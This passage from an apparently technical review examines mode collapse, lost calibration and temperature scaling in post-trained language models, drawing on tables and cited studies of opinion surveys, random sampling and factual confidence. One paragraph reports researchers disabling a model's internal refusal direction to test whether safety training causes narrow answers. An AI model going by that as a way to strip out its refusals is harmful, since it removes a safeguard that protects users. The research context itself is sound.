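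One of the eight prompts failed because the numbers the model drew were not random enough. The model had to draw a number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. On the 70/30 choice, any number up to 0.70 meant A. The model applied this rule correctly, but its draws ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time.

The answers came in almost the same order in every list for a given task, and the coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, so the lists were not 20 independent draws either. When the researchers asked for a list of only one answer, the collapse returned. The model seems to arrange its answers in a pattern with the right proportions, which it can do only when its earlier answers are in its context.

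Opinion questions test what a model knows better than prompts that already contain the odds, which the model can easily repeat. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point scales from OpinionQA and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 personas, defined by six traits such as age, income and party. The combined answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey results. When the researchers asked the model once for the public's percentages, the error was 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not help, as the error was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where the model's stated percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the combined answers.

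The researchers also had five personas answer 20 of the questions 50 times each. In 57 of the 100 combinations of persona and question, the answer never changed. Many people share a persona's six traits but disagree with one another, so a model that stands in for all of them should vary its answers more than a single real respondent, who would also tend to repeat an answer.

Meister and colleagues had found the difference between describing and sampling in 2024 and called it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They defined it as

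gap = (error of 30 answers in one reply) / (error of the stated distribution) − 1

The gap ranged from 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 44 per cent for Anthropic's Opus. By the same formula, GPT-4o's errors of 0.46 and 0.22 would give a gap of 109 per cent, but Meister and colleagues treat a series of answers in one reply as sampling, while Jang and colleagues group it with describing. Part of the earlier gap also comes from the small number of answers, since even 30 perfect draws would have an average error of 0.115.

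GPT-4 was also modestly more accurate than people at describing these distributions. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the same kind of distributions, the workers' error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4.

Meister and colleagues ranked five models, all of them post-trained, so their results cannot show when the gap arises. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared both abilities in their three pairs of base and post-trained models. The table gives the average error for the American public and six groups within it.

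| Model | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The base models' stated distributions and sampled answers were about equally accurate. Post-training made stated distributions slightly more accurate in two pairs and slightly less accurate in the third, but it raised the error of sampled answers by 0.12 to 0.20 in all three. The gap therefore opened mainly because sampled answers became less accurate. The comparison of stated distributions slightly favours the base models, because the researchers averaged several from each base model but took only one from each post-trained model.

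None of these models described opinion especially well. An even split over the options would have had an error of 0.271, while Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stated distributions, had one of 0.142.

As the previous section described, the post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups, so their answers still depended on whom they were playing. They were also worse than the base models at reproducing which groups differ most. Their correlations with the human pattern were 0.35 to 0.59, compared with 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models. Like GPT-4o in the swap test, the post-trained models seem to give a narrow set of answers to each prompt.

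### Whether the variety can return

Minor changes to a prompt can bring back alternative answers, which suggests that post-training did not erase them. Jang and colleagues repeated the persona survey, randomly varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona. The error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. On a subset of 20 questions, the average entropy of a persona's repeated answers rose from 0.145 to 0.562 nats, while changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had almost no effect.

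With the added variety, the differences between Democratic and Republican personas followed the real differences more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the variety was not merely noise. In two open models, the combined answers also moved closer to the distribution that the same model gave when asked directly. The models could evidently still produce the alternative answers. The result also weakens the value-shift reading, since a persona's opinion is not firm if it depends on the order of the options.

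Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to use training to restore variety in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. Given a prompt about a coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, the model assigned heads a probability of 0.678. The error was therefore already in the model's probabilities before sampling.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers and gave each one a reward:

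reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other 63)

Suppose the target is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and 60 of the 64 answers are A. For each A, 59 of the other 63 answers (94 per cent) are also A, so its reward is −0.47. For each B, only 3 of the other 63 (5 per cent) are also B, so its reward is 0.50. Training then makes B more likely until the shares are close to the target. The usual reward for a correct or preferred answer, by contrast, stays the same however often the model has given that answer.

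On new prompts that stated a country's opinions or the contents of an urn, the training removed 80 to 92 per cent of the error that remained after allowing for chance variation. When the prompts left out the percentages and the model had to infer them, the training removed 56 to 69 per cent. It also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 2.1 points. The loss of variety was largely reversible, at least in this model.

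The method needs some variety in the answers. If all 64 are A, they all earn the same reward, so training gives no answer an advantage over the others. At odds of 2.5 million to 1, like GPT-4o's on the 70/30 choice, B would almost never appear in a group of 64.

The study also found limits to the claim that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from. The untrained model named the type of distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90 per cent of the time for five of six common types. But when it wrote out probabilities for less familiar types, its median error was 0.71, no better than when it sampled. Naming a distribution, writing out its probabilities and sampling from it are separate abilities, and small models may have only the first.

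### Other explanations for missing variety

A simulated survey can show too little variety without mode collapse. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three open language models predict each Taiwanese voter's answers to 14 questions from that voter's answers to 28 others. They then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. The ratios were 0.85, 0.84 and 0.67 for the language models, and 0.72 for a random forest, a conventional statistical method that they trained on other respondents to the same survey.

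Any method designed to predict each individual's answer correctly will favour common answers, so its predictions will vary less than people's answers do. This is a reasonable explanation for why some survey simulations are narrow. However, Ku and colleagues measured the spread across different respondents, while mode collapse concerns repeated answers to the same prompt. The explanation also can't account for the random-number results, because that task doesn't involve predicting an individual's answer.

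Ku and colleagues also tested whether safety training was responsible for the narrowness, by disabling the direction in each model's internal activity that leads it to refuse requests. The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in OpenAI's gpt-oss, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma 3. Refusal training therefore does not generally explain the narrowness. The edit leaves the rest of post-training in place, so the test provides little evidence about post-training as a whole.

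Models can also vary too much. Skobelev and colleagues compared the four post-trained models from their opinion surveys with human programmers, measuring how similar two Python programs for the same task tended to be. Before any further fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Yet Qwen3.5-4B had been too narrow on all three surveys. A loss of variety on every subject would not produce that contrast. But some of the extra variety may be mistakes, since the human programs were all accepted solutions and the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

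Skobelev and colleagues also show why fine-tuning on limited data can err in either direction. Let C be the chance that two independent answers agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. If p is the target distribution, q is the fitted model's distribution and b is the average error in each probability over many training runs, then

average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σᵢ bᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ

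The first two terms on the right are never negative, so they can only make the model more repetitive than the target. The last term is negative when training leaves common answers too rare. If the target is 0.9 to 0.1 and the model always learns 0.7 to 0.3, the chance that two answers agree is 0.58 instead of 0.82, so the model is too varied.

In an experiment with an artificial language, small models trained from scratch were too varied on the smallest datasets and mostly too repetitive on larger ones. Qwen3.5-2B began close to human variety, but a little fine-tuning on human answers to one survey made it more than twice as repetitive as people. It returned to human variety, as described earlier, after about 3,000 examples. A narrow distribution can therefore also mean that a model has seen too few examples of the answers it is supposed to imitate.

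A model's answers may also become more alike because each one now covers several views. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and its chat version 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. Most of the base model's replies argued for yes or no, while most of the chat model's presented both sides. The chat model's replies were about 11 times as long and shared more of their vocabulary with one another. GPT-4 usually rated a base model's reply as unhelpful when it contained information that the chat model had left out.

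Later work suggests that this only partly makes up for the loss. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, described earlier, single answers still left out most views. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite newer work by the same group in which post-trained models underrepresented the spread of human views on open questions. The move also can't explain collapse on random numbers, since a single number can't present both sides. But GPT-4o's lists show a similar pattern, in which each reply contains the right mixture and the replies barely differ from one another.

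### What collapse means for opinion answers

If a post-trained model can put 0.9996 on the number 17, its 0.99 on "strongly support" is weak evidence that it holds a value. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

odds of a value after seeing a narrow answer = odds before × P(narrow | value) / P(narrow | no value)

Suppose a model gives narrow answers to 95 per cent of questions on which it holds a value and to 80 per cent of those on which it does not. A narrow answer then multiplies the odds that it holds a value by only 1.19, which raises the probability from 50 to 54 per cent. If the second figure were 10 per cent instead of 80, the same answer would raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. A confident opinion would therefore be better evidence of a value in GPT-5.4, which spread its random numbers fairly widely, than in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the same number every time.

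Mode collapse does not explain which answer a model settles on. It is consistent with either strong support for a policy or strong opposition to it. If each model settled on an answer at random, models from different companies would often give opposite advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that they usually agree, so something must push them in the same direction.

When asked for a number from 1 to 10, post-trained models favoured 7 in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests. The 12 changed favourites show that the leading answer can change even when no value is at stake. In an opinion survey, a changed leading answer is still evidence against pure sharpening, but it is weaker evidence of a value than it would be if the leading answer never changed in random-number tests.

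Even a preference that holds across related questions may reflect a convention about how answers should look. The typical post-trained model avoided multiples of ten in every range where Ansari could test this, perhaps because round numbers do not look random. Similarly, a model could choose "depends on the situation" on many moral questions because it has learned that this looks like a suitable reply, without favoring any side.

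## Lost calibration, and what it means for questions without a correct answer

A language model is calibrated on factual questions if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.70 should be correct. Calibration describes a set of answers, and it differs from accuracy. A model that is 70 per cent confident in every answer and right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

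Under the lost-calibration reading, post-training has broken the match between the probability a model gives an answer and how often such answers are correct. Strong evidence supports this for factual questions. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so the reading makes sense for them only once we decide what the model's probabilities should match.

### Calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups:

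ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |aₘ − cₘ|

Here, group m contains nₘ answers, with accuracy aₘ and average confidence cₘ. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with two options each, and post-training sharpens its probabilities with an exponent of 3.

| Questions | Share correct | Base model's confidence | Confidence after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 50 harder ones | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

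The base model's error is 0.02, because confidence and accuracy differ by 0.02 in both groups. After sharpening, the gaps grow to 0.119 and 0.151, and the error rises to 0.135. The model still picks the same answers and gets 75 per cent of them right.

A model could get a perfect ECE of zero here by reporting a confidence of 0.75 on every question. The Brier score avoids this flaw by averaging the squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The base model scores 0.171, the model that always reports 0.75 scores 0.188, and the sharpened model scores 0.189.

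Another measure, AUROC, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, AUROC is 0.67 both before and after sharpening, so the model has lost calibration but can still tell which answers are more likely to be correct as well as it could before.

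### What post-training does to factual confidence

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Few developers have published such a comparison since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the reports for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

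Current evidence therefore comes from open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in its usual chat format, to separate the effect of training from that of the format.

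| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, training added 0.13 to the calibration error and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy rose in all six pairs, but the models' confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether their answers were right.

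The same study found that the post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The researchers showed each model a question and an answer, placed the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. When the models instead chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points. Because the models' confidence depended on who appeared to have given the answer, it cannot be purely an estimate of whether the answer is right.

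Asking a model to state its confidence does not reliably avoid the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found GPT-4's stated confidence much better calibrated than its token probabilities. But in the newer open models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found errors of 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages in the chat format. Their test was demanding because the models had to rate all four options separately, including the three wrong ones.

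*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains the pattern by what each kind of training optimises. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning minimise the average of −ln q(answer) over the training examples, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning and DPO reward better answers and contain no term that ties a probability to a frequency. After the post-trained Qwen3-4B received more supervised fine-tuning, its average error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Its AUROC also rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so excessive confidence was not the only original fault. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement may not extend to other subjects.

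Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also makes models more overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Because accuracy was rising too, they used a version of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

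They also argue that any optimum of such training puts all the probability on a single correct reply, unless developers add a term that rewards entropy. That claim is too strong. Every mixture of correct replies earns the same reward, so a model that always gives one reply is only one of many optima, though training may drift towards it for the reasons given in earlier sections.

### Calibration over meanings

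These studies mostly use the probabilities of single tokens. A free-text answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one token or sentence doesn't measure the model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence.

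In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and these were typically overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

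Nakkiran and colleagues explain why predicting text could produce calibration that nobody trained for. Take all the questions on which a model gives its leading meaning a probability c, and let a be the share it gets right. If training multiplied the odds of that meaning by e^τ, the model's average loss would change by

ΔL(τ) = ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ

The slope of this at τ = 0 is c − a. A model that is 70 per cent confident but only 60 per cent accurate can therefore reduce its loss by becoming less confident, until c equals a. The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help. It conjectures that pre-training finds these adjustments, and supports this with weaker theorems and experiments.

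The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. This is consistent with the finding that step-by-step reasoning harms calibration even in base models. On school mathematics, their most common final answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was much lower than its accuracy.

For an opinion question, the "right" answer in this argument is whatever text came next in the training document. The theory therefore predicts that a base model's probabilities will match how often each opinion appears in its training text, but it gives no reason to expect them to match a national poll.

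*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. To count distinct meanings, the paper grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the post-trained model 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1 per cent of questions for the base model and 28.5 per cent for the post-trained one.

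The drop is real, but the 3.58 figure depends on the test setup. Grouping by characters measures wording more than meaning, so some of the base model's nine groups probably had the same meaning. The answers were also limited to 40 tokens. When Liu allowed 200 tokens on a set of 50 questions, the post-trained model's average rose from 3.02 groups to 8.30, and the share of questions with a single group fell from 32 to 8 per cent. Other post-trained models barely differed from their base models. For example, Tülu 3 produced 9.31 groups, compared with 9.46 for its base model.

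Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning, based on results from another model family. In that family, the average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO. Those two drops are about the same size, so the case against DPO depends on the number of questions with a single group, which rose from three to eight out of 200.

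If all ten answers agree, confidence based on counting them is 100 per cent, whether the shared answer is a fact or a misconception. On such questions in the full set of 790, agreement between samples could not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.500). The entropy of the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.603, so the probabilities still contained a little information about uncertainty that the answers no longer showed.

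### Three things an opinion probability could match

For a question such as whether to support a policy, there are at least three candidates.

Measuring calibration against the truth requires a correct answer. Some survey questions contain a factual part, such as whether a policy would raise employment, but most of what surveys cover has no agreed answer. A researcher can still calculate expected calibration error (ECE) by treating one option as correct, but the result measures agreement with that choice.

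If the target is a population, the model's probability for each option should equal the share of people in it who hold that view. This is well defined for a single question if someone has polled them.

If calibration is measured against the model's own answers, a probability of 0.99 should mean that the model gives that answer 99 times in 100. With one fixed prompt and one-letter replies at a temperature of 1, this holds automatically, because the software picks each answer with that probability. The comparison is a real test when the probability comes from another wording or format, or from the model's own forecast of what it will say.

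Wording can make a large difference to a model's answers. Suppose a model has a 0.99 probability of supporting a policy under six wordings of a question and a 0.01 probability under four others. Over all ten it supports the policy about 60 per cent of the time, so anyone who tried only one wording would badly overestimate how settled the answer is. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to such rewording than its base version.

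A model can match any one of these targets and miss the others. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the more popular answer to each of a set of two-option factual questions, and that answer is right on 90 per cent of the questions. Three models favour the popular answer on every question, and each predicts that it will give that answer in 99 per cent of its replies.

| Probability of the popular answer | Error against the truth | Error against the population | Error against its own forecast |
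|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0 |

All three models have the same accuracy. Whether one of them is miscalibrated depends entirely on which column's target it is measured against, so a claim of lost calibration is incomplete unless the study names its target.

The targets also correspond to different kinds of uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question itself, as when it has several valid answers, from uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Standard calibration measures treat the two alike. A probability of 0.55 may reflect a public known to be divided 55 to 45, or a model with no information about public opinion.

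The strongest form of the lost-calibration reading, that a model's probabilities no longer match the frequency of anything, is therefore false for sampled opinions. If a post-trained model answers "strongly support" 99 times in 100, its probability for that answer matches how often it gives it. That probability may no longer match the truth or the distribution of opinion in a population.

### Whether an assistant should match a population

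In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define distributional pluralism as this second kind of calibration, in which the distribution of a model's answers matches a population's. They consider it essential when a model stands in for people, as in simulated societies or trial runs of a survey. They also recommend comparing whole distributions instead of average answers, since both populations and models have distributions.

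Slocum and colleagues extend the case to ordinary assistants. They argue that because many people now get information from language models, a model that gives the majority's view 99 per cent of the time may reinforce that view at the expense of others. They call a model well calibrated if its outputs match the preferences of the population it learned from. They designed their modified training objective, described earlier, to make such calibration possible.

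They use the same objective to improve calibration on factual tests. Both problems may well have the same cause, since raising preferences to a power of 10 or 100 distorts both kinds of probability. But fixing one does not automatically fix the other. If 80 per cent of raters prefer an answer that is right 95 per cent of the time, a model that gives the answer a probability of 80 per cent matches the raters but is underconfident about the fact.

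The main objection is that nobody trained an assistant to report population shares, and most users do not ask for them. If 100 users asked whether to support a policy, an assistant that matched the made-up poll would tell 55 of them to support it strongly and 10 to oppose it strongly, and none would learn how opinion is split. Giving every user the same description of that split would serve them better, even though the answers would then have no spread. Post-trained models can often state such shares fairly accurately when asked.

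Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Someone has to choose which population the model should match, and a general assistant has no obvious one. A model that matched its population would express harmful views as often as people hold them. Random variation is also undesirable where developers need tight control over behaviour.

The word "lost" is also questionable because it implies that the base model had this calibration. The base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested were mostly much closer to American opinion than their post-trained versions were, but hardly closer than an even split over the options would be. There is therefore clearer evidence that post-training narrowed the spread of their answers than that it removed any knowledge of how the public divides.

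The objection no longer applies when a researcher explicitly asks a model to answer as a random member of the public. The target is then the population's distribution of answers, so a model that gives the same answer every time has failed the task.

### Why standard scores mislead when people disagree

Even researchers who want a model's probabilities to match the distribution of people's answers can measure calibration wrongly. Datasets often reduce several people's judgements to one "correct" label by majority vote, and expected calibration error (ECE) then compares the model's confidence with how often its answers match that label. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show that this penalises a model for accurately representing the distribution of people's judgements.

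The argument uses an imaginary perfect model that knows the exact share of people who chose each label. Its top answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 1. Its confidence in that answer equals the majority's share, which is below 1 whenever anyone disagrees. ECE counts the whole difference between accuracy and confidence as error.

The test used sentence pairs that the dataset's creators had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed on them. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The perfect model had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier from 2019, had 0.14.

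The same score would favour narrowing in the made-up poll. If "strongly support" were counted as the correct answer, a model that reproduced the public's 0.55 would have an error of 0.45, while the post-trained model at 0.99 would have an error of 0.01.

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with the human distribution on each question: the difference in entropy, whether the options are in the same order, and the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. For the base model in the poll, entropy is 0.15 nats too high, the order is right and 0.15 of the probability is misplaced. For the post-trained model, entropy is at least 1.10 nats too low and 0.44 of the probability is misplaced. Its three losing options share the remaining 0.01, and how that is split determines both their order and whether post-training sharpened the distribution or shifted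 it.

The two kinds of score can change almost independently. Rescaling RoBERTa's confidence cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the misplaced probability fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. However, the better measures need many judgements per question and cannot distinguish real disagreement from careless labelling. Using them also assumes that the model should match people, which is reasonable for a task about how readers understand a sentence but disputed for an assistant's opinions.

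### Telling lost calibration from the other readings

In its pure form, lost calibration makes the model's probabilities too high or too low. The options stay in the same order, and the model can still give more than one answer.

| Test | Lost calibration alone | Value shift alone | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options after post-training | Unchanged | Often changes | May change |
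| Factual answers with a probability of 0.99 | Right much less than 99 per cent of the time | May be right 99 per cent of the time | May be right 99 per cent of the time |
| Random numbers and stated odds | Answers vary, perhaps at the wrong rates | Answers vary | Nearly always one answer |

A model can lose calibration without mode collapse. The sharpened model in the first example still gives its second choice 23 per cent of the time on the harder questions, although 40 per cent would be better calibrated. Conversely, a model that always gives the same correct answer has no spread in its answers and no calibration error.

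An early result supports treating some of the damage as purely an error of scale. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 on every task largely repaired one tuned model's factual calibration. But post-training usually changes more than the scale. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the smaller Gemma model's accuracy rose from 49 to 57 per cent with the same prompt. Its leading answer must therefore have changed on at least 7 per cent of the questions, and sharpening alone cannot change which answer leads.

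The difference between lost calibration and mode collapse is one of degree. Raising the exponent in the example from 3 to 20 would turn a confidence of 0.60 into 0.9997, and the model would in practice never give its second choice. When a prompt itself states the odds, the two failures coincide. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that instruction tuning put more of the total probability on the relevant options but reduced the entropy among them too far, and this collapse made the models' probabilities wrong. The models also favoured particular words and positions over the numbers in the prompt.

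Value shift overlaps with lost calibration for a different reason. If raters' slight preference for an answer raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.99, the model has come to favour that answer for its content, and its probabilities have also moved away from the share of people who give each answer. Overconfidence on factual questions shows that the model's probabilities are too high in general, but not which of these two changes matters more for a given opinion. Training on facts also rewards correct answers, so part of the rise in factual confidence is justified. A researcher who uses factual questions to estimate how much post-training sharpened a model's opinions has to subtract that part first.

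## What adjusting the temperature can and cannot correct

Suppose post-training did nothing to a model except sharpen it, raising every probability to the power g. Setting the temperature to g would then reverse the change exactly, because the two powers cancel:

(pᵢ^g)^(1/g) = pᵢ

In the made-up poll, sharpening with a g of 10 raised the probability of the base model's top option from 0.40 to 0.99. A temperature of 10 returns it to 0.40 and restores the probabilities of the other three options. If narrowing were always of this kind, researchers could correct for it before comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

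### Repairing factual confidence

The best evidence for adjusting the temperature comes from factual questions, where a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of the tuned model in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). A single temperature would not have worked so well if post-training had distorted confidence very differently from task to task.

Newer models also benefit from temperature adjustment. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each type of question, such as multiple choice and yes/no, using 3,884 questions kept out of the test. The adjustment helped most with Gemma 4 models that had no extra training, whose raw probabilities were overconfident. It raised the study's capability score by 6.7 points for the 31-billion-parameter version and 10.0 points for the 12-billion one. For the Qwen models trained in the study,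 many of the best temperatures were below 1, so the adjustment increased the models' confidence in those cases.

In these studies, researchers fit the temperature to labelled data and use it to correct a list of probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* contrasts this with the more common use of temperature in language models, where a user adjusts it by hand to make the text more varied. Several of the problems below arise because this second use changes what the model writes instead of only rescaling probabilities.

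### What happens to a shift

Adjusting the temperature never changes the order of the options, so if post-training has changed which option is most probable, temperature cannot change it back. The table shows the effect of temperature on three post-trained models from earlier sections, each of which puts a probability of about 0.99 on one option. Each model's temperature is set to restore the base model's entropy of 1.32 nats.

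| Option | Base model | Sharpened only, T = 10 | Shifted towards "strongly support", T = 7.4 | Shifted towards "somewhat oppose", T = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Somewhat support | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Somewhat oppose | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Strongly oppose | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

After the adjustment, the model that shifted towards "somewhat oppose" still gives that answer the highest probability, about twice what the base model gives it. A higher temperature would shrink the answer's lead over the others but never reverse it.

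The shift towards "strongly support" is easier to miss because adjusting the temperature almost hides it. After the adjustment, only about 5 per cent of the probability would have to move to match the base model. A researcher who saw such a close match might conclude that post-training had changed only the spread, although it did not sharpen this model at all.

The earlier test with a related question would reveal the mistake. If the base model gives support a probability of 0.45 on that question, applying the same shift and then a temperature of 7.4 gives about 0.65. If post-training had only sharpened the distribution, with a g of 7.4, that temperature would have restored the probability to 0.45.

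The same limit applies when a prompt includes the odds. For the coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, the small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues tested gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent. Raising the temperature moves that figure towards 50 per cent but never below it, so the probability of heads remains at least 49.5 percentage points too high.

### Gaps too large for the setting

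Even when the order is right, the temperature needed may be out of reach. If two options differ by Δ nats and should have shares a and b, the temperature that produces those shares is

T = Δ / ln(a/b)

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang and colleagues found gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 nats between GPT-4o's top two answers. Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 16.5, but the interface allowed a maximum of 2. At 2, the gap would still be 7 nats, and the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,100 attempts.

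No single temperature would correct all of these gaps, either. A 3.75-nat gap needs a temperature of 4.4 to give 70/30, and a temperature of 16.5 would flatten it to about 56/44. For a fair coin, the formula divides by zero, because only an infinite temperature can make unequal probabilities equal.

Researchers who can read the log-probabilities of all the options can divide them by any temperature afterwards, whatever the interface's limit. They cannot do this with counts of sampled answers, because an option that never appeared in the sample has a share of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

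Raising the temperature limit would not solve the problem for sampled answers, because temperature acts on every token in the model's vocabulary, not just the answer letters. Suppose the four letters in the sharpened model share 0.999 of the probability, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 evenly. The model would produce one of the four letters in 69 per cent of attempts at a temperature of 1.5, in 10 per cent at 2, and in about one attempt in 6,000 at 10, the temperature that restores the base distribution.

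Real models fail over a similar range of temperatures. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models on 36 prompts at temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For most models, the share of valid answers held steady up to 1.5 and collapsed at higher temperatures. GPT-OSS-20B and the Llama 3.2 models were losing valid answers by 1.5. Higher temperatures brought some larger models a little closer to the target distributions. For example, Qwen3-14B's distance from the targets fell from 0.246 at a temperature of 1 to 0.209 at 3. But on ten of the twelve models, even the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, left larger errors than fine-tuning did.

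### Temperature on words and on whole replies

Slocum and colleagues note that raising the temperature restores lost variety well when the answer is one token, as in multiple choice, but quickly damages longer text. They asked a preference-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At the normal temperature, the model kept reusing the same name and family relationship. At 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words, and one published example breaks down into fragments of program code.

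The damage arises because the setting rescales the probabilities afresh at each token. If a reply y consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, its probability under token-level temperature is

Πₖ q(yₖ | earlier tokens)^(1/T) / Zₖ

where Zₖ makes the probabilities at step k add up to 1 and depends on the tokens so far. A long reply gives the model hundreds of chances to pick an unlikely token, and every later token has to follow from the mistake. Sequence-level temperature instead rescales the probability of the whole reply once:

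q(y)^(1/T) / Z

Here Z is the same for every reply, so the replies keep the same order of probability. Applying temperature to each token can change that order. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and "No" 40 per cent, and follows "Yes" with "definitely" 70 per cent of the time and "probably" 30 per cent.

| Reply | T = 1 | Token-level, T = 2 | Sequence-level, T = 2 |
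|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, definitely | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Yes, probably | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

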